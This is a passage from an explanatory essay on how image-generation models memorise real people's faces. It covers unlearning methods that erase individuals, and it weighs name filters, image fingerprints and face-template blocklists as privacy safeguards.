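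The second woman is a senator with 5,000 pictures. That is roughly ten times the highest threshold for faces, so a user of an early Stable Diffusion model could expect a good likeness from her name alone. FLUX.1 might not produce one. Near copies depend on how often the same photograph appears in the training data, so a total of 5,000 different photographs doesn't predict them. But if newspapers have reprinted her official portrait for years, a model could reproduce it almost unchanged. Nasr and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion returned a near copy of Ann Graham Lotz's Wikipedia photograph when prompted with only her name.

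Because of its training, the model can depict the senator from her name alone, whereas a user who wants to depict Nora has to find a photograph. The company therefore has a reason to take extra care over requests that name the senator, but that reason has little to do with consent. If she had licensed all 5,000 pictures, the model could reproduce her face just as well, and she would need the same protection from sexual images. The view that people in the data are owed specific protection leads to the right practice here, but partly for the wrong reason. A company should decide where to take extra care by testing which people the model can depict from their names.

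The third woman survived childhood abuse, and pictures of the abuse circulate in many copies, none labelled with her real name. Typing her name into the model should therefore produce a stranger's face. This protects her from people who know her name, but she also can't use it to check whether the model retains her face, which could still appear in response to another prompt.

The greatest danger to her from the training itself is that the model will produce a near copy of one of her pictures. Repetition in the data raises that danger, and so might the rarity of such scenes in the rest of it. The number of files in circulation doesn't show how often her pictures occur in this scrape. A series can exist in hundreds of thousands of files worldwide and contribute only two or three links to a dataset, which would be far fewer than the hundred near-duplicates behind most of the 2023 copies. The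 company can't test whether the model reproduces her pictures, because generating such images is a crime in most countries. Creţu and colleagues used harmless pictures instead in their research, for legal and ethical reasons. Anyone who already has the abuse images could also supply them to a model, whether or not it trained on them.

Her case most strongly supports dealing with the data and the model. Nobody can lawfully measure what the model retains of her, and a single mistake would show her abuse to a new audience, so the company shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt. If it finds her pictures in its data, it should delete them and retrain or withdraw the model. Comparing outputs with the fingerprints of known images is a sensible extra protection while any version of the model is in use.

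### Contributing without being recoverable

A picture can shape a model even if no one can recover it from the model. Majhi and Bagchi trained small models on image sets of different sizes and generated 500 pictures from each model. The model trained on 200 images reproduced 128 of them, the one trained on 500 reproduced 74, and the one trained on 1,000 reproduced two. They found no copies from models trained on 2,000 or more images, though those images were all the models had to learn from.

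Nora's photographs are probably like that. They may have slightly improved the model's pictures of runners, but nothing in the result can be traced to her. If a regulator asked whether the model held her personal data, the company might truthfully say it could find none, even though it had used her photographs.

This is much more troubling for the survivor, because her pictures may have helped the model depict the abuse of children in general, even if nothing it generates looks like her. A model may be able to depict abuse without training on any, but training on records of real abuse can only add to that ability. She has good reason to want the model retrained without her pictures, to end her part in this ability. But the model would lose very little of it, because it also comes from records of other children's abuse and from millions of lawful pictures. The ability also puts at risk many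 children who have never been in any dataset.

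## Whether a model can be made to forget one person

A company can remove a person's influence on a model by retraining it without their pictures, but few companies would do that for every request. Unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead, and some take only seconds or minutes. Researchers have shown that these methods can stop a model from depicting a chosen celebrity. It is harder to do this without changing how the model depicts other people's faces, and researchers have hardly tested the methods on private people.

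Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, distinguish two goals. For models that sort things into classes, unlearning traditionally means producing a model much like one that never saw the unwanted data:

U(θ₀, D, F) ≈ A(D without F)

Here D is the training data, F is the part to forget, A is the training procedure, θ₀ is the original model's parameters and U is the unlearning method. Full success would be removal. For image generators, researchers usually aim only for suppression, which means making the unwanted output very unlikely.

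Feng and colleagues give three reasons for not judging generators against a retrained model. Retraining costs too much, two training runs on the same data produce different models, and a retrained model may still produce something like the deleted pictures because it learned from similar ones. The last reason matters less to someone who wants her pictures out of the model, since a likeness learned entirely from other people's photographs doesn't use hers. But it means retraining may not stop every output that upsets her.

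### Training a model away from a name

One of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), dates from 2023. An image model can make each of its noise estimates with or without a caption. The difference between the two estimates is the caption's effect. ESD reverses that effect for one caption, such as a celebrity's name:

goal = ε₀(x) − η [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)]

In this formula, x is the noisy picture, c is the name, and η sets the strength of the push. The original model's noise estimate is ε₀(x, c) with the name and ε₀(x) without it. ESD then trains a copy of the model to minimise ‖ε(x, c) − goal‖², the squared distance between the copy's own estimate for the name, ε(x, c), and the goal. After training, typing the name steers the picture away from the celebrity's face.

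Other methods give the model a substitute to aim for. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, write the general form like this:

minimise ‖ε(x, c) − ε₀(x, a)‖² + ‖ε(x, p) − ε₀(x, p)‖²

If c is "Barack Obama", the substitute a might be "a man". The symbol p stands for the things the model should still depict. The first term makes the new model respond to "Barack Obama" as the old one responded to "a man". The second penalises any change in how the new model responds to p. This kind of training typically takes thousands of rounds, because the method has to repeat the comparison on many pictures with different amounts of noise.

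### Editing the layers that link words to pictures

A faster approach changes only the layers that connect a request to the picture. Software first turns the words into lists of numbers called embeddings. In the linking layers, a grid of numbers, W, converts each embedding into a signal that guides the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) looks for a new W that gives the target's name a harmless signal and leaves other signals alone. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, set out the problem that it solves:

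minimise Σᵢ ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W pⱼ − W₀ pⱼ‖²

W₀ is the original grid, each cᵢ is the embedding of a name to erase, and cᵢ* is the embedding of its harmless substitute. Each pⱼ is the embedding of something to preserve. The first sum is the erase term and the second is the preserve term. Because this is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points on a graph, it has an exact solution that needs no training:

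W = (Σᵢ W₀cᵢ*cᵢᵀ + Σⱼ W₀pⱼpⱼᵀ) (Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ)⁻¹

This solution can alter people it was supposed to preserve, just as a best-fit line can miss some of the points. Suppose that every embedding is a single number and W₀ is 1. The target's embedding is 1, her substitute's is 0, and a similar person's is 0.5. The formula minimises W² + (0.5W − 0.5)², which gives W = 0.2. The target's signal falls from 1 to 0.2, as intended, but the other person's signal, which should have stayed at 0.5, falls to 0.1.

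Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a preserved embedding overlaps with the target embedding by a factor λ, measured in a way that accounts for all the embeddings in the problem, its signal moves at least λ times as far as the target's. In the example, λ is one half, and the preserved signal moves by 0.4 while the target's moves by 0.8.

They address this by allowing only edits that have no effect on the preserved embeddings. The calculation takes seconds, and they report that when erasing objects and artistic styles, it preserved other concepts better than earlier methods did. But each additional protected person restricts the possible edits further. In the one-number example, no edit is possible, because any change to W would also affect the second person. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses embeddings of 768 numbers, so 768 fully independent protected embeddings would rule out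 every edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the concepts closest to the target, so somebody has to decide whose faces are closest.

### Steering the model while it runs

A company can also leave the parameters as they are and alter each request on its way through the model. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, do this in the part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that reads the words:

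1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes the model's internal state as a long list of features, z, of which only a few are active at once.
2. They compare the features in requests that name the target with those in other requests. The 48 features that best separate the two groups give a direction, d, that points toward the target.
3. For each new request they measure how far it points that way, as α = max((z − m)·d, 0), where m is the average for requests about other things.
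4. They subtract that amount, z′ = z − sαd, and pass the change on to the model. The strength s runs from 0 to 1.

A request that doesn't point toward the target has an α of 0 and goes through unchanged. Even at full strength, the subtraction stops at the average for other requests, so it can't overshoot and ruin the image as a fixed subtraction can.

The team wrote 4,000 prompts covering 100 celebrities but erased only eight of the celebrities, including Barack Obama, Scarlett Johansson and Lionel Messi. For each one, they also checked four similar people, such as Joe Biden for Obama. They used face recognition software to compare pictures from before and after the erasure. A score of 1 means the same face, and a score near 0 means unrelated faces. The erased celebrities scored 0.160 and the similar people scored 0.760. The quality of the model's pictures hardly changed across 10,000 ordinary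 captions.

These are good results from a small test. The two averages come from 38 and 56 comparisons, and the software found no face in about a fifth of the pictures meant to show a target. Even before erasure, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws some celebrities so inconsistently that its pictures of the same person scored as low as 0.15 against each other. For those people, a score of 0.16 after erasure is very little evidence that the erasure worked.

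The method picks up some descriptions as well as names. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal that Elon Musk's name did. The directions for Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo overlap more than most, so erasing one footballer could still affect the other. Shivam and colleagues intend the method for hosted models, because someone who runs the code themselves can bypass it.

### Damage to other people

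Older methods can do far more harm to the faces they should leave alone. Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased Angelina Jolie from a fast version of Stable Diffusion that makes a picture in four steps. They then used a celebrity detector to count how often her face and other famous faces were still recognisable:

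| Method | Jolie recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| CePU, the team's own method | 0% | 55.1% |
| SAFREE, which works at run time | 0% | 44.9% |
| UCE | 0% | 26.2% |
| ESD-all, one version of ESD | 0% | 0.4% |

By the usual test of whether the target has gone, all four methods succeeded completely. ESD-all did so by making nearly every celebrity unrecognisable.

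CePU uses pairs of pictures, one showing the target and the other an edited copy in which someone else replaces the target. It trains the model to favour the edited copy and penalises changes to the model's other output. It did about as well when the team used it to erase Brad Pitt. On an earlier version of the same model, though, Jolie was still recognisable in 19 per cent of the pictures requested of her.

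ESD's designers made it for models with many more steps, which may explain part of its poor results. UCE did much better when Shivam and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They scored each method by subtracting the change in similar faces from the change in the target's face, and only their own method scored higher than UCE. So a method's results on one model are weak evidence of how it will do on another.

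When a model loses Pitt's face along with Jolie's, Pitt probably isn't harmed, since nobody needs an image generator that can depict him. A company might prefer a model that couldn't depict any real person by name, because everyone would get the same protection without having to ask, though satirists and history teachers would lose something. The more serious problem is that a model damaged this badly may also get worse at drawing people in general, which would give its owner good reason not to use the method at all.

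### Why a name is a poor handle

All of these methods start from words, such as a person's name. They suit a senator with 5,000 captioned pictures, because a model may be able to draw her from her name alone, but they don't help Nora, the runner with four photographs on a club website. If her name already produces an invented face, the model has no link between her name and her real face for an engineer to remove.

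Most private people in a web scrape are probably in an even weaker position, because their captions don't name them. A holiday picture might have the caption "family at the beach". Making the model forget those words would damage every beach picture it generates without removing the family's faces. *Unlearning the Unpromptable* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the things people want a model to forget, including individual faces, can't be singled out by any prompt. The paper doesn't count how many captions lack a name.

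Targeting a person's name can also erase too little or too much. Pham and colleagues point out that "the first Black U.S. president" identifies Obama without naming him, so a method that targets only his name leaves other ways to prompt for him. Feng and colleagues similarly criticise early methods for changing how the model responded to certain words while leaving it able to produce the face. Erasing a broad word can damage related concepts. Pham and colleagues give the example of "man", whose removal also makes a model worse at depicting women. Ordinary names pose a similar problem, since many people share a name like Maria Garcia.

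To erase a person, Pham and colleagues train on the name in many settings, such as "Henry Cavill waving", instead of the name alone. They report roughly 50 per cent better erasure of celebrities, as scored by a GPT model. This helps with famous people who can be described in several ways, but the method still needs words that make the model produce the right face.

### Starting from a face

Some image generators take a face as their input. Arc2Face, which researchers built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, receives 512 numbers that face recognition software has computed from a photograph and draws new portraits of the same person. Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted ESD to this model. They found the original version unsuitable because Arc2Face draws a generic face when it has no input, and steering toward that face can spoil the picture. Their method steers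 toward a particular other person, the anchor:

goal = ε₀(x, a) − η [ε₀(x, f) − ε₀(x, a)]

Here f is the face to forget and a is the anchor's face. The first part trains the model to draw the anchor, and the part in brackets pushes it further from the original person. A second term, weighted ten times as heavily, keeps the model's output for other faces unchanged. The method changes only about 4 per cent of the parameters, in the layers that best tell people apart.

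The team erased 50 people, one at a time, starting from a fresh copy of Arc2Face each time. They measured how closely the generated faces matched the average of each person's photographs. Similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.31 for the erased people and from 0.75 to 0.72 for everyone else. The closest competing method reduced similarity nearly as much for the erased people, to 0.32, but also reduced it to 0.44 for everyone else. Scores for picture quality barely changed.

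Smaller tests on ten people show a tradeoff between the parts of the formula. When the method only imitated the anchor, with η at 0, similarity to the erased person stayed at 0.56. When the team dropped the term that protects other people, similarity to the erased person fell to 0.05, which is almost perfect forgetting. But similarity for everyone else fell to 0.23, and the model began to turn other people into the anchor.

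To make the anchor, the team picks someone moderately unlike the target from a collection of celebrity portraits and averages that person's photographs. One person's request to be forgotten therefore makes the model draw something closer to another real person, who didn't ask for that. These scores don't measure this problem, which a company could avoid by using an invented face as the anchor.

### Photographs that users supply

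Nora's main risk is that somebody will use one of her pictures to make new ones. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *IREU*, address this in FastComposer, which makes portraits from a user's photograph and a written request. They retrain only the image encoder, the part that turns the photograph into numbers, and leave the image generator unchanged.

They start with one photograph of the person and use face-swapping software to put another face into the same scene. The encoder describes both pictures, and the numbers that differ most between them presumably carry the identity. The method keeps the 40 per cent with the largest differences and moves only those:

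z′ = z + α (M ⊙ Δz)

In this formula z is the encoder's description of the original photograph, Δz is the difference between the two descriptions, M blanks out the other 60 per cent, and α sets the size of the shift. Training then minimises

0.1 × ‖E(photograph) − z′‖ + ‖E(other) − E₀(other)‖

where E is the new encoder and E₀ is the old one. The first part moves the person's description to z′, and the second keeps descriptions of other people where they were.

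After the team erased one person, the generated faces had a similarity of 0.01 to the photograph used in training and 0.15 to new photographs of the same person. When it erased five people together, the figures were 0.02 and 0.15. Portraits of other people made before and after the erasure had a similarity of 0.85 in the first test and 0.78 in the second. A simpler version that shifted all the numbers erased the five people just as well, but it left the faces of other people looking almost nothing like their photographs.

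The team also asked 54 people whether pairs of pictures, one from before the erasure and one from after, showed the same person. They said yes for 7 per cent of the pairs when the method had erased one person and for 12.5 per cent when it had erased five. With an earlier method, the share rose from 28 to 59 per cent.

The new encoder also worked without further training in PhotoMaker, a different portrait generator that uses the same kind of encoder. That could save a company with several products a lot of work.

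IREU comes closer than the name-based methods to what Nora needs, but it has little to do with whether a company trained on her pictures. It needs one photograph of her, and a woman whose pictures no crawler had ever found could also send one. If this kind of protection works at scale, there is a strong case for offering it to everyone equally, whether or not their pictures were used in training.

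### Forgetting a picture without using words

Lee and colleagues work with a model that produces random faces resembling the celebrity portraits it trained on. It takes no requests, so there is no name to erase or supplied photograph to intercept. Their method edits the target's portrait to show a slightly different face and trains the model to restore the edited version.

For the target's picture, the training program compares the model's estimate with a false answer instead of the noise it really added:

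ε′ = (xₜ − √ᾱₜ · s) / √(1 − ᾱₜ)

The noisy picture is xₜ, the edited portrait is s, and ᾱₜ measures how much of the original picture remains under the noise. The formula gives the noise that xₜ would contain if the picture underneath were the edited portrait. The method trains the model on these false answers along with true ones for other portraits. Where the two kinds of training conflict, it drops the conflicting part of the forgetting training.

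To test the result, the team added noise to the target's portrait, let the model restore it, and used copy-detection software to compare the restored image with the original model's version. They counted a similarity score below 0.4 as forgotten. A single portrait scored 0.19, and four celebrities erased one after another scored 0.21. An earlier method scored about the same on forgetting but changed the model's other faces more. Each run took 240 training steps.

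This measures whether the model still reproduces one portrait, not whether it can draw that person from another angle or at another age. Lee and colleagues tried the method on a much larger model, Stable Diffusion 3, with incorrect pictures of the Irish and Japanese flags and of the Persian king Xerxes, but they didn't test it there on a private person's face.

Their mathematical argument also shows how much their goal differs from removal. They prove that, in a simple regression problem, replacing a data point with a well-chosen substitute can change the result less than deleting the point would. This is an advantage for a company that wants its model to stay the same, but someone who wants her picture's influence to end is asking for deletion, however much that changes the model.

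### Many requests at once

A company that offered unlearning to one person would have to offer it to others. *SUGAR* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests removing multiple people from EG3D, a 3D face generator from an older family of models. An earlier method, GUIDE, turns every forgotten person into much the same average face, which damages other faces and lets an observer guess who has asked to be forgotten. SUGAR learns a different replacement face for each person.

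It then trains the generator to produce the replacements, with a penalty for disturbing parameters that matter to similar faces:

loss = forgetting loss + λ · ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Each θᵢ is one parameter, θᵢ⁰ is its original value, and Fᵢ is large if changing the parameter would alter faces close to the forgotten ones. With this penalty, the team doesn't have to recheck every protected face during training, which would take too much computation as the number of faces grew.

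Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the faces of people who were not forgotten still looked like themselves:

| People forgotten | SUGAR | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

These figures are for celebrity portraits that the model had not trained on. For faces from its training data, SUGAR's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. The paper also reports a score of 0.36 for a forgotten face after a single request, so after fifty requests the bystanders scored about as badly as that first forgotten person had.

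In a study with 60 participants and 20 forgotten people, participants matched the bystanders' faces correctly 86 per cent of the time with SUGAR and 1.9 per cent with GUIDE. For forgotten people, 80 to 100 per cent of participants failed to find a match with either method. So a face that the software scores at around 0.4 for similarity can still be recognisable, and the decline in the table probably overstates the damage a viewer would notice. The decline is still steep for fifty requests, though the paper reports that SUGAR can forget up to 200 people.

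Requests would also arrive over months or years. Nguyen and colleagues ran SUGAR four times in a row, each time starting from the previous result, and its example pictures degraded less than GUIDE's. Four rounds are weak evidence of what would happen after four hundred.

### The effort per request

Nobody knows how many people would ask to be forgotten, but the number could be large. The audit of CommonPool estimated that automatic blurring had missed a face in at least 100 million of the dataset's images. If one in a thousand of those images led to a request, a company would receive 100,000 requests.

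The computing time would be manageable. CePU takes about 15 minutes per person on one graphics processor, so 100,000 requests would take 25,000 hours, or a little over ten days on a hundred processors. At an assumed price of a dollar an hour, that comes to $25,000, far less than the roughly $600,000 it cost to train the original Stable Diffusion. Steering at run time seems to need even less computing. Shivam and colleagues trained their autoencoder once, in two hours, and each person added after that takes up less than a megabyte, so the data for 100,000 people would fit on a laptop.

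But this arithmetic holds only if the requests are independent, and SUGAR's results suggest they aren't. IREU needed 1,000 rounds of training for one person and 12,000 for five, so the work per person more than doubled. With 100,000 people on the list, almost any face would be similar to the face of someone on it. Methods that protect similar faces could then do little, because many of those faces would belong to other people on the list.

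Staff time might cost more than computing. For PIU, researchers chose the 50 people by hand and had about 15 photographs of each. A company would need to collect pictures, confirm that they showed the person making the request, and check afterwards whether the model had become worse at drawing other people. Retraining has the advantage here, because one run can leave out any number of people's pictures without causing that damage.

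### People the tests leave out

PIU, IREU, CFS, CePU, and the face experiments by Lee and colleagues all used celebrities, who are convenient test subjects because researchers can get many pictures of them and the models can usually draw them well. The results therefore apply mainly to people with many photographs in the data. The published tests don't settle whether a private person would be easier to erase, because the model has learned less about her, or harder, because there is less for the method to target.

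These studies mostly used small or old models. EG3D produces only faces, as does Lee and colleagues' face generator, and FastComposer, Arc2Face and CFS all depend on early versions of Stable Diffusion. None of the studies erased a person from one of the large commercial systems that most people use in 2026. Shivam and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark for erasing one person while preserving similar ones, so each team picks its own celebrities and scores. Most of those scores come from face recognition software, so they are probably less reliable for Black and Asian people, as they were in the NAMESAKES study.

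The survivor whose abuse images are in the data would have the most trouble using any of these methods. The word-based methods have no name to start from. The face-based methods need photographs, and the company can't legally hold the ones that show her as the model may have learned her. She could send a recent photograph, but an adult's face may be a poor guide to the same person's face at five. Even with an innocent picture from the right age, the company couldn't lawfully test whether the model had forgotten her, so these methods give it no real alternative to retraining.

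## Whether refusing on one person's behalf means recognising that person

A company that can't remove what its model has learned about a woman can still have its service refuse requests about her. To enforce a general rule against sexual images of real people, the software only has to detect that a request involves a real person. To refuse requests about her in particular, it has to identify her, so the company must keep something to recognise her by, such as her name, a fingerprint of a particular picture, or a description of her face.

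### What each safeguard has to store

A hosted image generator can refuse at several points between the request and the finished picture.

The first safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train the model that reads the request on examples of what to decline, until it declines similar requests too. This suits broad categories better than a list of individuals, because developers would have to write each person's name into the examples and repeat the training whenever somebody joined or left the list. The result would also be unreliable. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, argues in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025) that models are so unpredictable that only a coarse filter can keep a particular word out of their output.

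A request filter is separate software that checks the user's words before the model receives them. To protect one person, it needs her name, any nicknames and common misspellings. It can't help if the user uploads a photograph without naming the person in it.

To do that, the company needs to check uploads. A general check looks for signs of a real person, a child or nudity, without working out who anyone is. To protect one person, the software needs either fingerprints of particular pictures of her or a face template, which is a list of numbers that face recognition software computes from a photograph.

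The last check examines the finished picture before the user sees it, and it needs the same kinds of data. Only this check can catch a near copy or a likeness that the user never asked for.

Companies can run general versions of all of these without a list of people. In the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) promises "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn, and it can keep that promise without knowing who is in a picture.

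### ChatGPT's blocked names

In late November 2024, people discovered that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An image generator with a list of blocked names would have much the same problems.

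OpenAI told Zittrain that it treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the people. The filter was a patch from early 2023, hardly changed since. It ran separately from the model and sometimes cut in halfway through a word. According to Ars Technica, it didn't apply when developers used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, so it protected people on the list in ChatGPT but not in products built that way.

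A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, and it lifted the block within days. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?* describes another David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester, who for years had trouble with travel, payments and academic correspondence because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block. A similar filter in an image generator could reject a request for a birthday card for anyone named David Mayer.

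The refusals also revealed who was on the list. Once people knew that some names stopped ChatGPT, they tried others, published the ones that also stopped it, and guessed what those people had in common. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. The block was probably meant to stop ChatGPT from repeating the false claim, but it gave reporters a reason to mention it again.

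For a survivor of child abuse, exposure of this kind could be far worse. If people knew that a company kept a list of abuse victims, anyone who suspected that a colleague had been abused could type her name and see whether the service refused. The list also wouldn't protect her much, because the pictures of her abuse don't carry her real name. It would link her name to the abuse, which the training data doesn't do.

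A company could hide the list by having the model treat a listed name like any name it doesn't know and draw an invented face. Nobody outside the company could then tell a listed woman from an unknown one. This would work reasonably well for private people, but users would easily notice if the model suddenly gave a senator a different face. A senator has less to lose if people find out she is listed, though, because objecting to fake pictures of herself reveals nothing shameful.

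Some of the people on OpenAI's list had not asked to be there. Zittrain never objected to anything ChatGPT produced about him. He learned that someone at OpenAI had spot-checked a few professors' names around 2023 and presumably found made-up claims about him. Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complains that people who looked him up got an error message for more than a year. He told reporters that OpenAI had never contacted him. Both men were removed from a widely used research tool without any say, so a company that wants to protect people by name should ask them first.

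Scorza, an Italian data protection regulator, asked OpenAI for deletion. He had publicised a way to make the company delete the data it held on a person, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that OpenAI apparently responded by blocking his name. If so, it responded to a request to hold less information about him by adding him to a list, which it must keep for as long as it wants the block to work.

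Zittrain wants companies to disclose interventions like these, because they can involve social and moral judgments. This is fair, but publishing the blocked names would expose the people who most need privacy. A company could instead publish its criteria, the number of people on the list and a way to appeal.

### Fingerprints of known pictures

Fingerprints avoid most of these problems because they identify a picture and not a person. PDQ, a widely used method that Meta released in 2019, shrinks a picture and records its broad pattern of light and dark as 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, software counts the places where their fingerprints differ:

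distance = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in the same place in the two fingerprints. A perfect copy has a distance of 0, and two unrelated pictures differ in about half the places, which gives a distance of about 128. Meta suggests counting any distance up to 31 as a match, which allows for changes such as a smaller file size. Two different photographs of the same woman will usually be as far apart as photographs of two different people.

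StopNCII, a free service that Meta developed with the British online-safety charity SWGfL, uses fingerprints to stop people from sharing intimate images without consent. A woman worried about a picture opens the website on her own phone or computer, which computes the picture's fingerprint. SWGfL says the image never leaves her device. StopNCII receives only the fingerprint and passes it to participating companies, which compare it with the pictures people upload. If there is a match, they check whether the picture breaks their rules before acting on it. Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses* lists Google, Meta, Reddit, Pornhub, OnlyFans, Snap, Microsoft Bing and X among the participants.

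StopNCII.org's *FAQ* explains that a user gets a case number and a PIN and doesn't have to give a name, telephone number or email address. She can delete the picture afterwards, because the fingerprint keeps working without it. She can also withdraw the case, though participating companies may keep acting on fingerprints they have already received.

A thief would therefore learn much less from a stolen list of fingerprints than from a list of names or faces, though the theft would not be harmless. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye showed that a neural network could turn PhotoDNA fingerprints back into blurry, thumbnail-sized pictures. Anyone who already had an intimate image could also check whether its fingerprint was on the list and, if it was, learn that the woman in the image had probably asked for help.

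StopNCII has other limits. Cropping a picture or adding a filter can prevent a match, and its video fingerprints, made with MD5, match only exact copies. The woman must have a copy of the picture, which rules out someone whose former partner holds the only one. She must have been an adult when it was taken, since a separate service, Take It Down, handles images of minors. The picture must also be nude or sexual, so Jessica Guistolise, who testified in Minnesota, could not have used StopNCII to protect the family photograph that a man took from her Facebook account. She could have submitted the fake nude he made from it, but only once she had a copy.

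Most of StopNCII's partners run sites where people post or find pictures, but a company with an image editor could use the same fingerprints. If someone uploaded a listed picture to alter it, the company could refuse the edit without anyone learning who was in the picture. It could also check the editor's output against the list to catch near copies, the main danger that training creates for women in leaked intimate images. Child-protection organisations already hold fingerprints of known series of abuse images. Lawyers for Jane Doe 1, in the suit against xAI, say these include the series that shows her.

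### Templates of faces

Fingerprints can't protect a woman from somebody who uses a new photograph of her, but a face template can. To make one, a program such as ArcFace turns a photograph into 512 numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then scores how similar they are:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In this formula, u is the template of the uploaded face and v is the template on the list. A score near 1 means the faces are almost certainly the same. The company has to choose the score above which it will refuse. A lower cutoff catches more pictures of the listed woman, including old or badly lit ones, but also blocks more pictures of strangers.

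A face template is nearly as revealing as a photograph, because Arc2Face, the generator that Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues worked on, can produce a recognisable portrait from it. If thieves stole a list of abuse victims' templates, they could see roughly what the victims looked like and search for them in social media photographs. A survivor could not protect herself by changing her name, because the search would use her face. Unlearning methods that start from a face need the same sort of data, at least while the company carries out the request.

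European law treats biometric data used to identify someone as sensitive, like information about their sex life, so a company would normally need explicit consent to keep a template of someone's face. A woman who asks for protection can consent for herself. But to find her among the uploads, the company has to compute a template of every uploaded face, and the other people in those pictures have not consented.

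Joining the list would also be more intrusive than using StopNCII. The company would have to check that each face belonged to the person making the request. Otherwise, a man could register his ex-wife's face and stop her from editing her own photographs. Anthropic's identity checks for Claude, its chatbot, show what this might involve. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that users with flagged accounts submit an identity document and a selfie. An outside firm, Persona, turns the selfie into a template and compares it with the document. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that some jurisdictions may count these templates as biometric data. Account holders go through these checks to keep their access, whereas a survivor would have to give the same things to a company that might already have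 trained on pictures of her abuse.

### False matches on a large service

Suppose a company keeps the templates of 10,000 people and its users upload a million photographs a day. Its software has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, meaning that it wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. Suppose also that each photograph shows one face and that none of the faces belongs to anyone on the list. The software compares every upload with every listed face, so

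expected false matches = 1,000,000 × 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 100,000 a day.

Some photographs will match more than one listed person, so the number of photographs the company wrongly stops is a little lower. If errors are independent, meaning that a false match with one listed person makes a match with another no more likely, the chance that a photograph matches somebody is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

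or about 95,000 photographs a day.

It is unrealistic to assume that false matches are independent, because a face that resembles one listed face is more likely to resemble others. If errors cluster, the expected total is still 100,000, but they fall on fewer photographs and repeatedly on the same people. A woman who looked like someone on the list might find that the service rejected almost every picture of her. The company couldn't explain why without revealing that the person she resembled was listed. Errors might also be more common for Black and Asian faces.

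The problem grows with the list:

| People on the list | Expected false matches a day | Photographs wrongly stopped, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

With a million people on the list, targeted refusal would amount to refusing nearly everyone, and it would have the added drawback of requiring a database of a million faces.

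Better software would produce fewer false matches. To get down to 100 a day with 10,000 people on the list, the company would need a false match rate of 1 in 100 million. It could get closer to that rate by raising the cutoff for a match, but it would then miss more pictures of the people it was trying to protect.

Having staff check each match would be expensive and intrusive. If 100 of the day's uploads showed listed people and the software caught them all, only about one match in 950 would be correct. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the matches would take almost 800 hours a day, and staff would spend nearly all of that time looking at private photographs of people who are not on the list.

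Those refusals also seem unlikely to achieve much. If the service already refuses to make sexual images of real people, as the EU's rule effectively requires, a face list affects only requests that the service would otherwise allow, such as brightening a wedding photograph. Most of the 95,000 mistakes would involve such requests.

The company could use the list only when its general filter can't determine whether the result would be sexual. Suppose there are 1,000 such requests a day. Checking them against the list would wrongly stop about 95 and let through the other 905, even though the people in those photographs might be hurt just as badly. Refusing all 1,000 would affect one upload in a thousand, protect everyone pictured and require no list of faces. Refusing for everyone is therefore fairer and more practical for uploaded photographs.

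Face matching makes more sense as a check on pictures that a model generates from words alone. If a user asks for a woman reading in a café and the generated face matches someone on the list, the service can draw a different face, and the user loses a few seconds. That could keep an innocent request from returning a clothed portrait with a survivor's face. But the company would still have to keep a template of her face as a child, and I doubt many survivors would want that.

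### Opting out of a likeness

Some companies let people, mainly famous ones, opt out of appearing in generated pictures. In March 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users make pictures of adult public figures by name, and said that any who objected could opt out. That suits the senator, because the model may know her face and the company only has to store her name. It would do little for Nora, the runner, whose name probably produces an invented face. Jess Asato is suing for what is in effect a court-ordered opt-out from Grok.

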